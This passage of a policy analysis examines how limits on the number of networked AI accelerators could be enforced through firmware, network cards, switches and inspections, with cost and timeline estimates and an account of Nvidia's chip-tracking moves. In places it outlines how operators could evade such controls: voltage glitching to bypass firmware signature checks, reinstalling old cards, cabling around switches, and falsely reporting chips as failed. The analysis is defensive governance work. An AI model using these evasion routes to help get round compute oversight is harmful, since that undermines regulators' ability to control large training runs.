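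The accelerator's maker would have to build this check and sign the firmware that contains it. That removes much of the reason for choosing the network card, which was to let another company enforce the limit without the accelerator maker's help. Checking scale-out switches would take even more cooperation, because the accelerator isn't directly connected to them. It would have to verify the network card, and the card's maker would have to make the card verify the switch.

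The work could still be split between the accelerator and a simpler card whose design outsiders could inspect. The accelerator would check one identity and encrypt its traffic, while the card would hold the list of peers and enforce the rule. The accelerator's maker would have less to add than if the link ports did everything. It might be able to make these additions through firmware, or it might need a new chip, depending on how the existing encryption circuits work.

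Somebody would also have to decide which cards to approve. Nvidia sells network cards and switches as well as accelerators, so it would have an interest in approving its own. If Nvidia decided, Amazon would need its supplier's permission to keep using Amazon cards, and Broadcom and AMD would need permission from a competitor. An independent body could keep the list instead, but Nvidia would still have to build accelerators that enforced it.

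Optical modules, the plug-in parts that connect fibre cables to network equipment, are a discouraging precedent. Some equipment makers have long designed their switches to reject other companies' modules, or have refused to support them, but independent suppliers sell compatible modules for most major brands and data centres use them widely. Equipment makers designed these locks to protect sales rather than to resist a state, so a check based on a well-protected private key should work better. Still, the market for compatible modules shows how strong demand for cheaper substitutes can be.

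Tying cards to particular accelerators would also make repairs harder. If each card in the example cluster worked with only one accelerator, and cards and accelerators each failed at a rate of 3% a year, the operator would need about 69 approvals a year instead of 35. Letting any approved card work with any approved accelerator would reduce the number of approvals, but the operator could then move cards between pods unless the card also checked which accelerators belonged together.

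### What Nvidia and the industry have accepted

Nvidia, the company with the most influence over these choices, has opposed built-in controls but has recently become more willing to track its chips. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its processors, Nvidia said they contained no kill switches or backdoors and that both were a bad idea. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* interprets this as concern about losing the trust of foreign customers. A renewable licence for the fast links would be close to what Nvidia rejected, but a permanent list of partners would not.

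The statement came during a dispute over the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 that would require makers of advanced AI chips to track where the chips are. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called for a review of whether this was technically feasible before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to the news site Infobae.

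Location checks would probably be much cheaper than a peer limit. Transformer reports research suggesting that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimated that the system would also need 100 to 500 servers around the world at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The industry has resisted even location checks, so it would probably resist a peer limit at least as strongly.

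Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's position. He said Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the US to verify the location and identity of their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement covers "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out computing power for AI. They will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia introduced in 2025, and Nvidia will inspect customers' sites after delivery.

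Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 2.5% of the roughly four million it shipped in 2023 alone. It has not said when the requirement will begin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nor has it disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

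Fleet Intelligence monitors hardware but does not limit which chips a GPU can connect to. TecnoAndroid describes it as an open-source program that runs on the operator's servers and sends hardware data to Nvidia. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, it can also attest that components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. But it cannot change settings, and a GPU in an approved location could join a cluster of any size.

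The announcement is more relevant as evidence of what Nvidia can demand from its customers. If it can make a cloud company install a tracking tool, it could probably also make restricted firmware a condition of sale. So far, though, Nvidia has expressed support for export limits rather than firmware restrictions. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the company said it had confidence in Congress and the administration to limit which chips companies can export to countries of concern, and how many. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, called this openness a notable shift. Nvidia's position is weak evidence of the views of Broadcom, Celestica or Arista, whose help a regulator would need to enforce a limit in the scale-out switches.

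Several US lawmakers want to attach chip-security measures to the annual defence bill. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act would reveal a chip's location but provide no way to disable it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would be closer to the renewable licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe, but the plan Foster has outlined does not restrict which other chips a licensed processor may connect to.

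## What can be done with clusters already installed

A peer limit built only into new chips would not affect clusters that are already running, which contain a great deal of computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that companies had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go into service, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating by then.

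The total has grown quickly since then. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the institute's data, says the peak 8-bit computing power of all AI chips ever sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the total would reach about 52 million H100 equivalents by the end of this year. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, gives a forecast of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, though that figure may also be in H100 equivalents.

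At this rate of growth, the chips in use today would provide 38% of total computing power in one year, 15% in two and 6% in three. But a small share can still be enough for a large training run. At peak speed, 1% of the chips operating at the end of 2025, or 160,000 H100 equivalents, could perform 10^26 operations in about a week.

### How long new chips would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governance hardware would displace chips without it 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start active work. This is the sum of the 1 to 4 years needed to put the hardware into all leading designs and the 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation is no longer useful for frontier development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

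The estimate assumes that manufacturers cooperate from the first day and that the two periods follow one another. It also assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent rate. Slower growth would keep old chips competitive for longer. The length of the first period is little more than a guess, because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules and Petrie and Aarne rely partly on reports that a major change takes about three years from design to sale.

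The displacement period comes from an Epoch AI analysis, which found that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every ten months. Since then, the computing power of all makers' chips has grown 2.6-fold a year, doubling every 8.7 months. If displacement speeds up in proportion, it takes 2.3 to 3.4 years, and the whole process takes 3.3 to 7.4 years. In October Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, which gives nearly the same result.

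Blackwell sales provide a rough check on the original estimate. They took off in early to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI, and by mid-2026 Blackwell accounted for half the peak computing power of all AI chips sold. If every chip sold after that were a Blackwell or newer, and growth continued at the same rate, the other half would shrink to 10% of the total by early 2028. That is about three years after Blackwell sales took off, which is consistent with the estimate.

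More frequent product launches may do less to shorten the design period. If a major change takes three years, a company that launches a new generation every year must be working on several at once, and the next one or two designs are probably too far along to change. Frequent launches mainly shorten the wait for the next generation when a feature misses its intended one, so they seem to reduce the estimate by months rather than years.

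Old chips lose their value faster for some kinds of work. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips accounted for 73% of the estimated capacity for running AI agents, compared with 50% of peak computing power. One reason is that a GB300, a Blackwell model, has about eight times the capacity for this work of an H200, a late Hopper chip. But the same estimates suggest Vera Rubin will have only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, so later generations may not displace their predecessors as quickly.

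Chips keep working after newer ones displace them, so an H100 that a leading developer no longer wants can still contribute to a training run of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years.

### Four ways to change the example cluster

The operator could install new firmware on the accelerators or the existing network cards, replace those cards, or change the switches. To compare the costs, suppose each accelerator is worth $30,000, the price used earlier for replacing data-centre GPUs. The example cluster's 1,152 accelerators are then worth about $35 million. If they last three years, a day of downtime wastes about $32,000.

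Large buyers rarely disclose what they pay for networking equipment, so the table assumes $2,000 for a network card and $50,000 for a leaf switch. It also assumes four technicians, who need half an hour for each server tray and five minutes for each cable. These figures are illustrative.

| Route | Devices changed | Whose signature | Downtime | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accelerator firmware | 1,152 accelerators | The accelerator's maker | A restart | $3.8–5.2 million if encryption slows training |
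| New firmware on existing NICs or DPUs | 1,152 NICs, or 288 DPUs in the newest racks | The card's maker | A restart at most | Development and testing |
| Replacement NICs | 1,152 NICs in 288 trays | The new card's maker | About 36 hours | $2.3 million for cards |
| Reconfigured switches | 36 leaf switches, or 864 cables | None; the operator's administrator can do it | A maintenance window, or about 18 hours for cables | Labour |
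| Replaced switches | 36 leaf switches | The switch's maker | 32 accelerators at a time | $1.8 million for switches |

#### New firmware on the accelerators

Operators can install firmware without opening any servers, but encryption could make this the most expensive option. To offset the training slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured, they would need 11 to 15% more hardware, which costs more than replacing every network card. Checking identities without encrypting the data would be cheaper but less secure.

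Once the firmware is installed, rollback protection stops the operator from returning to an older version. An operator with physical access could still try voltage glitching. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's power supply just as it checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the check can wrongly pass. Designers can reduce the risk by repeating the check, but they cannot add protective circuits to chips already in use.

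A more basic difficulty is that the operator can refuse to install the update. Petrie and Aarne point out that voluntary updates are enough if the operator wants to prove something about its chips, but not if a regulator wants to restrict the chips. An expiring licence could force later updates, but only after the operator had installed firmware that required a licence. The regulator would need other leverage for the first update, such as the power to close the data centre.

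#### New firmware on existing cards

The card's maker could make existing settings permanent, such as BlueField's Zero Trust mode, with no more downtime than a restart.

In the newest racks, where one DPU controls all the cards in a tray, updating 288 DPUs might be enough. In older clusters, each card would usually need its own update, and some cards lack a processor that could manage a signed list of peers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that assessing whether existing cards are suitable could take specialists 2 to 4 person-years.

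The new firmware would not stop anyone from removing the card from the server, so this approach would also need inspections or a second check in the leaf switches.

#### Replacement cards

A new card could contain security hardware that existing ones lack, including a guarantee processor with a published design. Petrie and Aarne expect designing this processor to take 10 to 40 person-years. They propose a wider project, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million, that would also develop a tamper-evident enclosure and software for checking workloads. Spread over a million cards, that budget would add $10 to $100 to the cost of each.

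Technicians would have to open all 288 trays in the example cluster to replace the network cards. If a server's network chip is soldered to its main board, they would have to replace the whole board. The operator could put the old cards back unless the regulator collected or destroyed them. Even then, the operator could buy others, so the new cards would need seals or an enclosure that joined them to the accelerators.

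#### Reconfigured or replaced switches

An administrator could load new access lists onto the 36 leaf switches in an afternoon, and could remove them just as fast. Moving cables takes longer but leaves visible evidence. To divide the example cluster into four separate networks of 288 accelerators, as described earlier, technicians would have to move 864 of the cables between the leaf and spine switches. Each leaf switch has 32 cables to the spine, and eight already go to the right spine switches, so the other 24 would have to move. The cables to the network cards could stay in place.

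Moving only these cables cannot enforce a limit of 72, because some racks share a leaf switch. Enforcing it requires either rules in the leaf switches or different cabling to the network cards. New leaf switches that accept settings only from a regulator would make those rules much harder to undo. The operator could replace the switches one at a time, disconnecting only 32 accelerators at each step, but a training run that used the whole cluster would have to stop.

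At the assumed prices, new leaf switches cost about 5% of the value of the accelerators, and new network cards almost 7%. Both probably fall within the 5% increase that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable under regulation, because that 5% is measured against the total cost of a data centre, including buildings, power and cooling. The operator could still run cables around the new switches, so inspectors have to keep checking the cables.

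### What older chips lack

The firmware route depends heavily on the age of the accelerators. Nvidia introduced its confidential computing mode with Hopper, so Ampere chips such as the A100 lack the features that came with it.

| Function | Ampere (A100) | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts only with firmware signed by Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proves its identity through Nvidia's attestation | No | Yes | Yes |
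| Encrypts data sent over PCIe | No | Yes, with some delay | Yes |
| Encrypts data sent over NVLink | No | No | Yes, for up to eight GPUs in one confidential machine |

New firmware cannot add a private key that the factory never fused into the chip. Nvidia could store a key somewhere else on an A100 board, but an operator could probably copy it more easily than a fused key. A Hopper chip can prove its identity, but without NVLink encryption an attacker could still redirect its data after the identity check.

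Nvidia has not published enough detail to show whether firmware alone could extend Blackwell's NVLink encryption from eight GPUs to a rack of 72, the number Vera Rubin's encryption covers.

Blackwell made up half of installed computing power by mid-2026, and older Nvidia chips and other companies' products made up the rest. The older Nvidia fleet is probably growing slowly, if at all. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Google's TPUs are becoming more important. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of this year, 65% more than in the second. Google would have to sign any new firmware for these chips.

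Network cards and switches can restrict chips of any age, because they do not need a key or an encryption circuit inside the accelerator. For an Ampere cluster, they may be the only practical options.

### Why physical access matters

The pods that Scher and Thiergart propose suit chips already in use, because only the networking equipment has to change. They say that plugging and unplugging cables would be enough until purpose-built equipment was ready, which they expect to take less than two years.

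This works only if inspectors can enter the data centre. In the United States, a law could give them that right. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 70% of the world's AI computing power is there, so domestic inspections could cover most installed clusters without a treaty. Inspections would not cover undeclared clusters or those in countries that refused to admit inspectors.

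The other three routes also need cooperation or access, because somebody has to install the firmware or fit the new cards. The main advantage of firmware is that, once it is installed, a willing operator could use attestation to prove remotely what its devices were running. But a genuine report from 1,152 approved cards does not show that the servers contain no others. Physical inspection of installed clusters is therefore hard to avoid, wherever the regulator puts the limit.

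Once inspectors have access, they can add monitoring that does not rely on the operator's equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that network taps could go on network cards, InfiniBand connections or switches, but says that tapping a direct connection such as NVLink would be very difficult. Taps could therefore reveal traffic between racks, but would probably miss traffic between two pods in the same rack. A tap on one 100 GB/s card would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record a random sample or analyse the data immediately.

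### Old chips under an international agreement

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third report in the series on flexible guarantees, proposes a census of chips that lack the new hardware, based on chipmakers' records and any government registers. Some of these chips could then go back for retrofitting, while the rest would remain in use under supervision.

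Inspectors would visit a random selection of registered chips to check that each was still under its registered owner's control and was not part of a powerful unregistered cluster. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a maximum size for clusters of ordinary chips, which governments could lower if supervision worked badly. This would amount to a peer limit enforced entirely by inspection.

They recommend registering even fairly weak data-centre chips, because a register is cheap and the chips might turn out to be more dangerous than expected. Consumer graphics cards could probably stay exempt as long as nobody gathered them in large numbers. Failed devices containing the new hardware would go to a trusted facility for destruction. The same rule would be useful for old chips, because an operator could otherwise report working chips as broken and keep them. At the failure rate assumed earlier, the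 example cluster loses about 35 accelerators a year, so false reports at that rate would yield 72 chips, enough for an extra rack, in about two years.

Aarne and Petrie expect the census to cover nearly all relevant chips fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies own most of them. The figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) only partly support this. Public information links 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

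Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a public search for large data centres had located only 15% of the chips, although a government with access to company records could find many more. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. If the example cluster used H100s, it would be about a ninth of that size, so satellites might well miss it.

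If governments also track every new chip from the factory, they need only one successful search for hidden clusters, when the agreement begins. Without this tracking, new chips could keep reaching hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten would put any clusters found later under supervision or dismantle them. If nobody can verify how known chips are being used, the last resort is to switch off their power. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable if all the chips are in supervised facilities, but it also stops legitimate work.

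Aarne and Petrie accept that some chips will escape control. They argue that developers with far more computing power will stay ahead and can use their systems to build defences, so an agreement has to control only the frontier as it moves. That argument is reasonable if the danger comes from having the most capable model, but weaker if a model trained with 10^26 operations is dangerous even when others have better ones. Better algorithms would let a hidden cluster achieve more with the chips it already has.

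### A possible order

The estimates above suggest introducing measures in the following order. This order is an inference, not a published plan, and it assumes that governments have the legal power to require each step.

1. **Straight away:** Operators declare their chips and network layouts. Inspectors count the equipment, install cameras and begin random visits. None of this needs new technology.
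2. **Within months:** Operators load access lists onto their leaf switches or move cables to separate the pods, and inspectors check the result. The limit is easy to reverse at this stage, so it depends on frequent inspections.
3. **Within about two years:** Purpose-built networking equipment replaces the temporary separation. Makers of network cards and switches issue firmware that accepts only approved settings, starting with models that already have secure boot.
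4. **In two to four years:** Replacement cards with independent processors become available, and accelerators that can support it receive new firmware. Petrie and Aarne give this period for retrofits and firmware updates if integration proves straightforward.
5. **In roughly three to eight years:** Accelerators with the limit built in displace the older generations in frontier development.

Because the last two steps take so long to design, work on them would have to begin at the same time as the first inspections. Inspectors would also have to keep visiting the older clusters after the new accelerators arrived, since the old chips could still connect to each other.
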